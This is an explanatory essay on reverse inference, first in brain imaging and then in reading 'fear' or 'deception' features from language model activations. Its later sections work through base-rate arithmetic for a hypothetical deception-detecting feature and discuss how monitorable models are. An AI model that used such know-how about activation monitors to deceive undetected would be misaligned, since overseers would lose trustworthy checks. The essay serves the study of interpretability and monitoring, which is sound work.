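# Reverse inference: what brain imaging teaches about reading emotions, beliefs and motives from a language model's activations

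## What reverse inference is, in brain scans and in language models

Reverse inference means inferring a mental process from an observed activation. For example, a researcher sees activity in a brain region where activity accompanied fear in earlier experiments, and concludes that the person in the scanner is afraid. Neuroscientists routinely reason this way, and over the last twenty years they have learned a good deal about when the reasoning holds. It is difficult because fear, belief and reward are constructs, the psychologist's word for properties that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from measurements such as brain scans or questionnaire answers.

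Researchers now read language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in much the same way. A model computes a great many intermediate numbers as it turns input into output, and researchers attach labels like "fear" or "deception" to patterns in those numbers. When one of these patterns turns up in a new conversation, people may conclude that the model is afraid or is deceiving someone. Researchers can read these numbers far more exactly than any scanner can read a brain, but that may not make the conclusion any safer. Brain imaging is a good place to start on this question because its mistakes are old and well documented.

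### What a brain scan records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen, rather than recording the firing of neurons directly. When neurons in a patch of tissue work harder, nearby blood vessels widen and fresh blood brings more oxygen than the tissue uses, which raises the signal. Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer (2022) recount in *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* that early work on rodents led to the suggestion that busy regions might look darker, because they would use oxygen faster. Experiments on people looking at visual patterns then showed that busy regions look brighter.

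The blood signal measured in a brain scan changes slowly. According to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, a medical review, it dips slightly for a second or two after a stimulus, peaks at about four to five seconds, and takes roughly another ten to settle. The scan is also coarse, giving one value for each voxel, a small cube of tissue usually a few millimetres across. A voxel contains a million or so brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* Himmelberg and colleagues report that in the primary visual cortex, the signal from even a tiny spot of activity spreads over about 3.5 millimetres.

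The blood signal that fMRI measures tracks neural firing rather well in the visual cortex. When researchers varied the contrast of an image, the signal in people rose in proportion to the firing rates that electrodes had recorded in monkeys. But vision scientists worked there because they could control what the neurons were doing, and the evidence from elsewhere is less reassuring. In his 2008 review, *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, Logothetis called the signal a surrogate for the mass activity of neurons. He described experiments in which the blood response stayed at full strength although the neurons had stopped firing, because the tissue was still receiving and processing input. He added that attention and arousal may change the signal more than the sight or sound under study does. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón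 and colleagues (2025) measured oxygen use alongside the usual signal. In about 40% of the voxels whose signal changed significantly during a task, oxygen metabolism changed in the opposite direction. These reversals were especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions that tends to become less active when a person turns to an outside task.

### How a region comes to count as "active"

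A living brain is never idle, so researchers produce the coloured patches in published images by subtracting the signal in one condition from the signal in another. They scan people in a target condition, meant to involve the process of interest, and in a control condition, meant to be the same in every other respect. They then compare the two signals voxel by voxel and colour the voxels where the difference passes a statistical threshold. So "region Z was active" means that region Z gave a higher signal in the target condition than in the control condition the researchers chose.

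Subtracting the control task isolates a process only if experimenters can add that process to a task without changing anything else. This assumption is called pure insertion, and Logothetis considers it untenable in all too many cases. He says most studies don't analyse their tasks closely enough to find out whether it holds. The threshold is also a problem, because a voxel that falls below it may still have been active.

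Such an experiment most directly supports a forward inference, that engaging a known process activates region Z. (In *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, Henson (2006) uses the term differently, to mean using two different activity patterns to decide between rival theories of a task, which does not require knowing what any particular region does.) The legal and ethical article *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* uses anxiety as its example. Researchers make people anxious, scan them, and learn which pattern of brain activity accompanies anxiety. The problem arises when someone finds that pattern in a new person and concludes that the person is anxious.

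### Poldrack's three-step argument

In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, wrote this move out as an argument. In slightly shortened form it runs:

1. In this study, brain area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were apparently engaged in mental process X.
3. So task A engages process X.

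The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Logicians call this error affirming the consequent: if X then Z; Z; therefore X. Rain always comes with clouds, but clouds can form without rain. The argument would be valid if the second step were that Z is active *if and only if* X is engaged, but almost no brain region meets that standard. The word "apparently" points to a less obvious weakness. Researchers in the earlier studies did not observe process X either, but assumed that their tasks engaged it.

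One of Poldrack's examples is *The neural basis of altruistic punishment* (2004), an experiment on revenge. People played an economic game in which a partner could abuse their trust. They could then punish the partner either symbolically, which left the partner's payoff unchanged, or effectively, which reduced it. While they decided, researchers scanned their brains using positron emission tomography, which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer. Effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum more than symbolic punishment did. Earlier work had tied this structure deep in the brain to reward, and the researchers took the activation to reflect the satisfaction people expected from punishing.

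They also found that people with stronger activation in the striatum were willing to pay more to punish, which Poldrack's summary leaves out. This helps their case because it connects the brain signal to something the subjects did, and people who pay for something ordinarily want it. But effective punishment differs from symbolic punishment in more than the pleasure it might give. It is an action with a consequence, and the striatum also takes part in choosing and controlling actions. Someone determined to enforce a norm might pay just as much without enjoying it.

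In the other example, researchers used fMRI to compare mother rats suckling their pups with mother rats given cocaine. They found more activity in the striatum during suckling and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". This goes further than the inference in the punishment study, because the researchers inferred how much reward there was as well as its presence. But cocaine activated the reward system in virgin females and suppressed it in the nursing mothers, so part of the difference came from the drug's effect on mothers rather than from suckling.

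Poldrack thought nearly every neuroimaging paper, his own included, used this reasoning somewhere, usually to explain brain activity that nobody had predicted. He did not want researchers to give it up. An invalid argument can still suggest a good hypothesis, and guessing at the cause that would best explain an observation is an ordinary part of science. Under Bayes' rule, the support for the guess depends on how selectively Z responds to X and on how likely X was to begin with.

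### The insula and the iPhone

The best-known public case came five years later, in a New York Times article titled *You Love Your iPhone. Literally* (Lindstrom, 2011). Martin Lindstrom, a branding consultant, wanted to know whether people are addicted to their iPhones, so he and a neuromarketing firm scanned eight men and eight women between 18 and 25 while they heard, or separately saw, an iPhone ringing and vibrating. He was most struck by activity in the insular cortex, or insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the surface of the brain, which he described as "associated with feelings of love and compassion". He wrote that the subjects showed none of the classic signs of addiction and that instead "they loved their iPhones".

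Lindstrom's argument follows Poldrack's three steps: the insula was active when the phone rang, the insula is active when people feel love, so people love their phones. He made the same kind of inference twice more in the same few paragraphs. Because the sound of the phone activated visual as well as auditory cortex, he concluded that his subjects "saw" the phone when they heard it. He also took the absence of a supposed brain signature of addiction to mean that they were not addicted. His article mentions no control condition, so readers cannot tell whether another sound, such as a doorbell, would have activated the same regions.

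Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied within days that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies, and that in studies of decision making it is associated more often with negative emotions than with positive ones. A brain region rarely corresponds to one mental state, so its activity could reflect any of several processes. The newspaper shortened their letter, and Poldrack (2011) put the full text online in *NYT Letter to the Editor*. In it, they also objected that the data had never gone through scientific review, and noted that some of them had made the same complaint about a similar article in 2007.

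That earlier article had interpreted brain scans of American voters looking at presidential candidates. Poldrack later quoted both pieces in his lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*. The 2007 piece took activity in the insula as evidence that people who disliked the politician John Edwards felt disgust at his picture, while the 2011 piece took activity in the same region as evidence that people loved their phones.

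### Inside a language model

Poldrack remarked in passing that the same problem arises when someone infers a hidden process from reaction times or any other observable, not just from fMRI. A language model's activations are observables too, so the problem also applies to them.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It has dozens of layers, and at each token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each position in the list is a unit, and its value on a given input is its activation. Training sets the model's weights, which determine how each layer computes its numbers from those of earlier layers.

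Researchers often look at combinations of units instead of single ones. If *h* is the list of activations at some token and *d* is a fixed list of coefficients, one per unit, then *d* defines a direction, and its activation is the sum *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …. A direction can capture a pattern spread thinly across thousands of units. It is roughly equivalent to a region in a brain scan, except that the researcher chooses it by calculation instead of by anatomy.

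Researchers call a unit or direction a feature when they treat it as standing for one concept. They find such directions in several ways. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that is often just one direction and a cut-off, on activations from labelled examples, such as true and false statements, so that it can predict the label for new activations. Another is to subtract one average activation from another. An emotion vector, for example, is the average over texts about one emotion minus the average over texts about others. Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The network learns the dictionary during training, without researchers specifying in advance what the entries should stand for.

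Two further techniques change the model instead of reading it. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Ablation means removing a unit, a direction or a larger part of the activation space from the computation and observing what changes.

Researchers study a model's activations because its statements and the reasoning it writes before answering, though easier to read, are an incomplete guide to what it is doing. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

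### The same argument about a feature

Suppose a researcher has a feature labelled "fear", and it becomes active while a model is answering a user who threatens to delete it. Poldrack's argument carries over almost word for word:

1. In this conversation, the feature was active.
2. On other inputs, ones that apparently involved fear, the feature was active.
3. So the model is in a state of fear in this conversation.

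For "deception", the second step might be that a direction was active when researchers instructed the model to lie, and the third that the model is lying now. These inferences have the same form as those from brain scans and the same gap, because something else could have caused the activation. The fear feature might respond to threats in the text, the vocabulary of horror stories, or a frightened character whose next line the model must predict. A direction that researchers found by instructing a model to lie might track the instruction rather than the lying.

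Researchers have weaker grounds for saying that a language model was afraid during earlier inputs than for saying that a person in a scanner was. An experimenter who threatens people with electric shocks has good independent reasons to think that they are afraid: they sweat, they say so, and the experimenter would be afraid in their place. With a language model, the earlier inputs are usually texts *about* fear. Whether the model itself was in any such state when it processed them is part of what the researcher wants to find out, so the researcher can't assume it as evidence.

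Labelling features from a sparse autoencoder differs from brain imaging in that researchers typically start with the feature, collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and ask what those texts have in common. A reverse inference also goes from the activation to what it indicates, so this method would largely provide the evidence needed if researchers looked at everything that activates the feature. Often they look only at the strongest cases. A feature that responds to fear at its peak may respond to many other things at half strength, and a new conversation may well activate it only at that level.

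### The two instruments side by side

A researcher with full access to a model can record every activation exactly, rerun any input, read the weights and change any part. Companies have this access for their own models, and anyone with enough computing power has it for models whose weights are public. A customer who only sends questions over the internet does not have it.

| | fMRI of a person | Full access to a language model |
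|---|---|---|
| Precision | A blood signal, blurred over millimetres and seconds | The number itself, for each unit at each token |
| Coverage | The whole brain, but only as averages over huge numbers of cells | Every unit in every layer |
| Repeatability | The person changes between one trial and the next | The same input gives the same activations, apart from rounding |
| Known wiring | No map of the individual connections in a living person | Every weight is open to inspection |
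| Intervention | Magnetic stimulation through the skull; accidents of injury and disease | Any activation or weight, singly or together |

A researcher can return a language model to exactly the state it was in before a sentence arrived, change one word of the sentence, and run it again. No one can do that with a person. Even showing someone the same picture twice doesn't repeat the experiment, because the brain's response to a repeated stimulus shrinks. This effect is regular enough that Logothetis describes a family of fMRI designs built on it.

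The advantage in the row on wiring is less useful at present than it looks. Logothetis counts some 10¹⁴ connections in the human cortex and doubts that tracing interactions neuron by neuron would make much sense even if it were feasible. A large model has far fewer weights, all of them readable, but reading hundreds of billions of numbers doesn't by itself explain how the model works. Being able to intervene is the larger advantage. Henson recommended checking imaging results against what happens when injury or magnetic stimulation disrupts the same region. That evidence is hard to get for most brain regions and most questions, while the equivalent test in a model may take an afternoon.

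Precision, coverage and repeatability all strengthen the first step of the argument, the report that Z was active. In the iPhone case, the letter that the New York Times printed disputed what Lindstrom took the insula's response to mean, not whether the insula had responded to the ringing phone.

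## How much one activation tells: selectivity and prior probability

Two people can agree that a brain region was active and still disagree about what was going on in the subject's mind. Poldrack proposed using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to calculate how much the activation should change each person's view.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let X be the process and Z the activation. The prior probability, P(X), is the chance that the process is engaged, as judged before the scan. A forward inference concerns P(Z | X), the chance of the activation given that the process is engaged. A reverse inference requires the posterior probability, P(X | Z), which is the chance that the process is engaged given the activation.

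The chance that X and Z occur together equals P(Z | X) × P(X). It also equals P(X | Z) × P(Z). Setting these equal and dividing by P(Z) gives

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) × P(X) / P(Z)

and the same steps for the case where the process is not engaged give

P(not X | Z) = P(Z | not X) × P(not X) / P(Z)

Dividing one equation by the other gets rid of P(Z):

P(X | Z) / P(not X | Z) = [P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)] × [P(X) / P(not X)]

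The left side is the posterior odds. The right side is the prior odds times the Bayes factor, which for a yes-or-no activation is its selectivity, or how many times more often Z occurs with X than without it. If a region is active 90% of the time when people are afraid and also 90% of the time when they aren't, its activity is no evidence of fear.

Poldrack illustrates the rule with rain and clouds. In his made-up climate, it rains on 20% of days, 30% of days are cloudy, and rain never falls from a clear sky. Every rainy day is therefore cloudy, but only 12.5% of dry days are (10 out of every 80), which gives a Bayes factor of 8. Seeing clouds raises the odds of rain from 1:4 to 2:1, or a probability of 67%. A third of cloudy days are still dry, even with a Bayes factor of 8 and no rain without clouds.

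The formula also limits how strongly the scan can support the iPhone inference. The neuroscientists' reply to Lindstrom gave a third as its upper figure for P(Z) in the insula. At that figure, P(X | Z) can't be more than three times P(X), because P(Z | X) can't be more than 1. Someone who gave love a 10% chance before the scan could go no higher than 30% after it, and only if love activated the insula every time.

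### Broca's area in 3,222 comparisons

Poldrack then tried the rule on one of the field's most familiar inferences, that activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe, means a person is processing language. He used BrainMap, an online database of published imaging results, which in September 2005 held 3,222 comparisons between conditions from 749 papers. He centred a cube 20 mm wide on a point that had been active in an earlier study when people processed the sounds and meanings of words, then counted the comparisons that reported activation inside the cube.

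| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons, or 8.5%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. By a convention that goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

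If language and no language seemed equally likely beforehand, the activation raises the probability of language from 0.5 to 0.69. But 0.5 is only a convenient starting point, and language comparisons made up 27% of the database. Someone who drew a comparison at random and learned only that the cube in Broca's area was active should put the chance of language at 166 out of 365, or 0.45, which means the comparison was slightly more likely not to involve language.

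The 27% figure is also not the right prior for a real case, because it reflects what researchers chose to study and what the database's curators chose to enter. Poldrack points out that people usually resort to reverse inference when the task was not designed to engage the process in question, which is when the prior is low.

The table also shows that a *missing* activation is weak evidence. The cube was inactive in 81% of language comparisons and 92% of the others, so finding it inactive lowers the probability of language only from 0.5 to 0.47. Lindstrom's argument from a missing signature of addiction would work only if addiction produced that signature nearly every time.

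The factor of 2.3 may be too low. If the control task also involves words, subtracting it removes much of the language activity. People may also have talked to themselves in the scanner during comparisons coded as something other than language. Both would pull the measured factor towards 1. Poldrack's main worry was that BrainMap's categories were too coarse, with "language" covering everything from speech to syntax. So the figure is an estimate of how strongly an activation in this cube indicated a broad category in the literature of 2005, and it could differ for narrower categories or other studies.

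### Smaller regions and better priors

Selectivity depends on the size of the region. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of 4, 12, 20 and 40 mm around the same point and got Bayes factors of 4.5, 2.4, 2.3 and 1.7. Starting from even odds, activation in the smallest cube raises the probability of language to 0.82, while activation in the largest raises it only to 0.63. This decline makes sense because a larger region includes more tissue that does other things, although a smaller cube catches fewer reported activations, so its estimate rests on less data. The part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area has roughly the volume of a 28 mm cube, which puts its selectivity towards the weak end of this range.

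An experimenter can't make a region more selective, though looking at a network of regions instead of one may help. Raising the prior is easier, either by choosing a task that is likely to engage the process or by collecting evidence from behaviour. Poldrack's example is a study in which Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people thinking about moral dilemmas. Some of the dilemmas were personal, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others. The researchers inferred from activity in three regions that personal dilemmas engaged emotion more than impersonal ones. They also timed the answers. In personal dilemmas, people took longer to call the act appropriate than inappropriate, and in impersonal ones the pattern reversed. The researchers took the slower answers in personal dilemmas as a sign that people were struggling against an emotional reaction.

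The response times contribute a Bayes factor of their own. Three observations that each multiply the odds by 2.3 together multiply them by about 12, which would turn weak evidence into strong evidence, but only if the observations are independent once we know whether the process was engaged. Three neighbouring voxels in one scan are far from independent. Response times and blood signals are closer to independent, but slow answers are ambiguous too, since people may hesitate over an unusual answer for reasons that have little to do with emotion.

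### Hutzler's defence

By the early 2010s some reviewers had begun to dismiss papers for committing "the reverse inference fallacy". The psychologist Florian Hutzler objected in an article published in *NeuroImage* in 2014. He argued that the inference can be strong if researchers calculate it for one task instead of for the whole imaging literature. Writing T for the task, the rule becomes

P(X | Z, T) / P(not X | Z, T) = [P(Z | X, T) / P(Z | not X, T)] × [P(X | T) / P(not X | T)]

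Poldrack mentioned in 2006 that the prior depends on the task, then dropped the task term, T, from his formula for simplicity. But the Bayes factor can also vary greatly with the task. If a region has five functions, its activation is weak evidence for any one of them across all psychological tasks, but in a task that involves only one of the five, the other four can't cause a false alarm.

The anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, shows both the appeal of this idea and its difficulty. Many papers took activity there as a sign of cognitive conflict, such as having to suppress a habitual response. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a brain imaging study of coaching, recounts later work showing that physical or mental effort activates the same region without any conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that across many tasks the region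 is active in 60% of trials with conflict and, because so many tasks take effort, in 40% of trials without it. The Bayes factor is only 1.5. Now suppose that in one task every trial takes the same effort, and the region is still active in 60% of trials with conflict but in only 5% of those without it. The Bayes factor becomes 12, which raises a prior probability of 50% to 92%. Such a task is hard to find because conflict usually makes a trial more effortful.

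Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis and said he would never use the phrase "reverse inference fallacy". But he objected that Hutzler's defence rarely applies, because researchers almost always use reverse inference in tasks where they don't know what to expect, and hardly ever draw on earlier data from a very similar task.

So Hutzler's version works when researchers have already run the task, or a close relative of it, both with and without the process, and when nothing else that activates the region varies along with it. Mature fields with standard tasks often meet these conditions. The method can then reveal something new about a patient or a variation on the usual experiment, but it helps little with anything more novel. *The Magical Activation of Left Amygdala when Reading Harry Potter*, a study of people reading about magical events, ran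 into this limit when interpreting activity in high-level regions of cortex. There was too little pooled data on natural reading to tell which of several mental processes the activity reflected.

Researchers who study language models can more easily satisfy Hutzler's condition. They can write a thousand versions of one prompt, half of which give the model a reason to lie, and count how often a feature is active in each half. The resulting Bayes factor applies to that prompt and others like it, but it may not hold for the more varied prompts that people see when they monitor a model in public use.

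### A deception feature with invented numbers

Suppose a feature is active in 90% of a model's deceptive replies and 1% of its honest ones, and the model deceives someone in 1 of every 1,000 replies. These numbers are invented, and the first two are generous. The feature's Bayes factor is 90, which is far above the threshold for strong evidence and about forty times that of Broca's area.

Out of a million replies, 1,000 are deceptive, and the feature is active in 900 of them. It is also active in 9,990 of the 999,000 honest replies, for a total of 10,890. So when the feature is active, the chance that the reply is deceptive is 900 in 10,890, or about 8%.

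The next table shows how the answer changes with the share of deceptive replies. It also gives the result for a feature only as selective as Poldrack's 20 mm cube.

| Share of replies that are deceptive | Probability of deception when the feature is active (Bayes factor 90) | The same with a Bayes factor of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 20% |
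| 1 in 2 | 99% | 69% |

The bottom row matters because researchers often test features on sets that are half deceptive and half honest. On such a set, 99% of the replies that activate this feature are deceptive. Someone who assumes the 99% also holds in ordinary conversations will be wrong in eleven of every twelve accusations of deception.

An 8% chance is still excellent for screening, because a reviewer who reads only the replies that activate the feature will find a deception in one of every twelve, instead of one in a thousand. But it is poor grounds for saying that the model lied in a particular conversation.

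Researchers can also require a stronger activation before they count the feature as active. If a higher cut-off flagged only half of the deceptive replies but just 1 in 10,000 of the honest ones, the Bayes factor would be 5,000 and the posterior 83%, but the other half of the deceptive replies would go unnoticed. Researchers also have to measure the rates over the same unit that they draw conclusions about. A feature that is active by accident on 1% of *tokens* will, if the accidents are independent, be active at least once in about 95% of honest replies that are 300 tokens long.

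### Units with more than one job

Nearly all of the false alarms in the example come from the feature's 1% rate on honest replies, so it matters what else can activate a feature. Researchers have worried about this for years with single neurons. In a language model, the neurons are the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block in each layer. An MLP neuron computes one number from the residual stream, the running list of activations that every block reads from and adds to. It then multiplies a fixed list of coefficients by that number and adds the result back to the stream.

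A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A well-known example, in a network that classifies images, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anyone who had seen only its response to cats and labelled it a cat detector would have wrongly inferred a cat when it responded to a car.

For most of the last decade the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many of them. In a space of *n* dimensions, only *n* directions can all be at right angles to one another, but far more can be almost at right angles. Two random directions across 4,096 units typically overlap by about 1/64, where 1 means they are identical. If a concept with direction *b* is present at strength *s*, a researcher who measures along another concept's direction *a* gets a false reading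 of about *s*/64. This interference is tolerable as long as only a few concepts are present at once. Each neuron takes part in many directions, so its activity alone reflects a confusing mixture of concepts.

If this is right, a single neuron in a language model is roughly like a large cube of brain tissue, and researchers should look for the underlying directions instead. Sparse autoencoders are largely an attempt to do that. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition is one account of the polysemanticity researchers observe. A network might have no more concepts than neurons and still store them in directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

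Superposition may also occur in one part of a model and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do, and that compressing everything would create too much interference. This is a prediction based partly on small artificial models, but it fits some recent measurements.

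### Neurons are more selective than researchers thought

In 2023, one of the best-known studies of sparse autoencoders rated how easily a person could interpret the neurons of a small language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. In an OpenAI project the same year, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks results like these were misleading. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that most neurons in modern models have a function a person can understand.

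The figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model made by Alibaba. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. The essay also reinterprets the early evidence from image networks. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the network that made researchers pessimistic. After later improvements in architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

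According to Cammarata, most of what looks like polysemanticity is a neuron coming to respond to related things as training goes on. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that the exact percentage depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as one thing.

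That caveat matters a great deal for reverse inference. Cammarata wants to know whether a neuron's responses make sense together, so it is not a problem if a *Titanic* neuron also responds to steam engines. But those responses are false alarms if someone is using the neuron to tell whether a text is about the *Titanic*. Labels like "deception" have especially many related topics. A neuron could respond to lies, poker, stage magic and detective novels, count as having a single coherent function, and still be a poor sign that a model is lying.

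*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the technical evidence behind the essay, using a newer Qwen model. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, another model could distinguish with 95% accuracy between passages that activated the neuron and random text.

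Random text is an easy alternative, because hardly any of it resembles what a given neuron responds to. An appendix by Tigges and colleagues describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role for tornadoes. When the neuron activates on a broad sample of text, the label "Colorado" may be right nearly every time, but in a chatbot for weather forecasters the same label could be wrong most of the time, without any change in the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that their descriptions are most precise for strong activations.

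In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a version of Meta's Llama adds the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John.

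The inputs that activate the neuron seem unrelated, but its effect on the output is coherent. If it fires, a researcher can reasonably infer that the model is more likely to produce the word "John", but not whether the conversation is about the Bible or computer security. The 1% figure therefore supports inferences about what a neuron is pushing the model to produce. It is not an estimate of P(Z | not X) for a label that describes the input, so using it that way in the formula would be a mistake.

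A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), comes closer to measuring the kind of selectivity that reverse inference needs. It tests how well single neurons detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or for similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a respectable result for neurons that weren't trained for the task, but it also suggests that when good labels are available, a combination of many neurons is still more selective than the best single one.

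In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep prediction error from rising more than 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. Having that many neurons at work at once makes it less practical to read a model's state one neuron at a time, though it doesn't show that any of them is unselective.

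The same post makes a more pointed criticism about models that contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Neurons inside an expert look unusually selective on the tokens the router sends there. In two such models, they looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead, so inneratom-ai attributes much of the effect to the sorting. This is Hutzler's conditioning inside the model, because a neuron can be very selective among the inputs it receives, much as a brain region can be within one task. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends much less on which token it is, and had not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure, but planned to test that figure.

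Single neurons now look more useful for interpreting models than researchers once thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) add to the evidence in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they find that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. It remains doubtful whether neurons are selective enough for psychological labels, since the state named is most likely to be confused with closely related ones. A selective neuron also isn't necessarily an important one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite work on image networks in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on it. They also cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded every selective neuron and could still decode details of the task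 from the rest of the population. So a researcher who finds no single neuron for deception can't conclude that the network contains no information about it.

### What counting can and can't supply

Poldrack counted 3,222 comparisons. Even if they were all independent, sampling error would leave his Bayes factor anywhere between about 1.9 and 2.7. Researchers with full access to a language model can count over as much text as they have the computing power to process. Tigges and colleagues compared the passages written to activate their neurons with the strongest activations in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Inferring a rare process requires a very low false alarm rate, and researchers can measure such rates by counting on this scale. If a feature stays inactive throughout 3 million honest replies, they can be about 95% confident that it activates on fewer than one in a million replies of that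 kind.

But somebody has to know that those replies were honest. Anyone who reads the text can check a label like "mentions Colorado", so full access more or less solves the problem for such labels. Whether a reply is deceptive depends on what the model takes to be true and what it is trying to bring about, and nobody can simply read those from the text. Mistakes in the labels therefore distort the measured rates. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the replies marked honest is really an undetected deception. A feature that was active on every deception and nothing else would appear to give false alarms at a rate of 0.1%, and its developers might spend weeks trying to fix the feature when the error was in the labels.

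The prior is no easier to obtain. Only the company that serves a model sees what its customers ask, and even the company doesn't know which replies were deceptive. It could try to estimate the prior from how often the feature is active. If *r* is that overall rate, *s* the rate on deceptive replies and *f* the rate on honest ones, the share of deceptive replies is (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). In the invented example, *r* is 1.089%, *s* is 90% and *f* is 1%, and the formula correctly gives 1 in 1,000. With full access, the company can measure *r* almost exactly, but a small error in *f* changes the result greatly. If researchers had put *f* at 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula would have given about 1 deceptive reply in 470. If they had put it at 1.1%, it would have given a slightly negative share, which is impossible.

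## How labels depend on the alternatives considered

The false alarm rate, P(Z | not X), is an average over everything else that might be going on. If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the alternatives to X, and exactly one of them holds whenever X doesn't, then

P(Z | not X) = P(Z | Y₁) × P(Y₁ | not X) + P(Z | Y₂) × P(Y₂ | not X) + …

The Bayes factor for X depends on the mix of alternatives, even if the region responds the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region is active in 40% of experiments on pain, 35% of experiments on fear and 10% of all others. If fear makes up 5% of the experiments that aren't about pain, the false alarm rate is about 11% and the Bayes factor for pain is 3.6. If fear is the only serious alternative, the Bayes factor is 1.1. Starting from even odds, activation makes the probability of pain 78% in the first case and 53% in the second.

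Anyone who labels this region "pain" relies on a comparison set, the alternatives they tested the label against. In 2015 and 2016, neuroscientists publicly debated whether a real region deserved that label, and much of the debate was about the comparison set.

### How Neurosynth links words to places in the brain

The argument began with Neurosynth, a database that the psychologist Tal Yarkoni created with Poldrack and others. Its software goes through published fMRI studies and records the coordinates of the activations each one reports and the words it uses often, without anyone having to read the papers. By June 2015 the database held 10,903 studies, over fourteen times as many papers as BrainMap had when Poldrack made his count for Broca's area.

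For any word and any point in the brain, these studies fall into the same four groups as in Poldrack's table, according to whether they use the word and whether they report an activation at that point. Neurosynth calculates a z-score and a posterior probability from the four counts. The z-score measures how surprising the association would be if the word and the activation were unrelated. The posterior probability is the chance that a study uses the word given that it reports an activation there.

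Calculating a posterior probability requires a prior, and *Still not selective* (Yarkoni, 2015) explains how Yarkoni and his colleagues chose theirs. "Pain" occurs in about 3.5% of the studies, "memory" in about 16% and "motor" in about 18%. If these frequencies were the priors, activation almost anywhere would suggest memory or movement more than pain, simply because more papers are about them. The frequencies also reflect what researchers choose to study, as BrainMap's do. So the team gave every word a prior of 50%.

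This makes words easier to compare, but the resulting percentages are easy to misread. A displayed 80% for "pain" means that if half of all studies used the word, 80% of those with an activation at that point would use it. This corresponds to a Bayes factor of 4, which gives a probability of only 13% when applied to the word's real frequency of 3.5%. The website used to call its maps of these associations "reverse inference maps". It now uses the more modest name "association tests", according to *Abductive reasoning in cognitive neuroscience* (Calzavarini and Cevolani, 2022).

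### The case for pain

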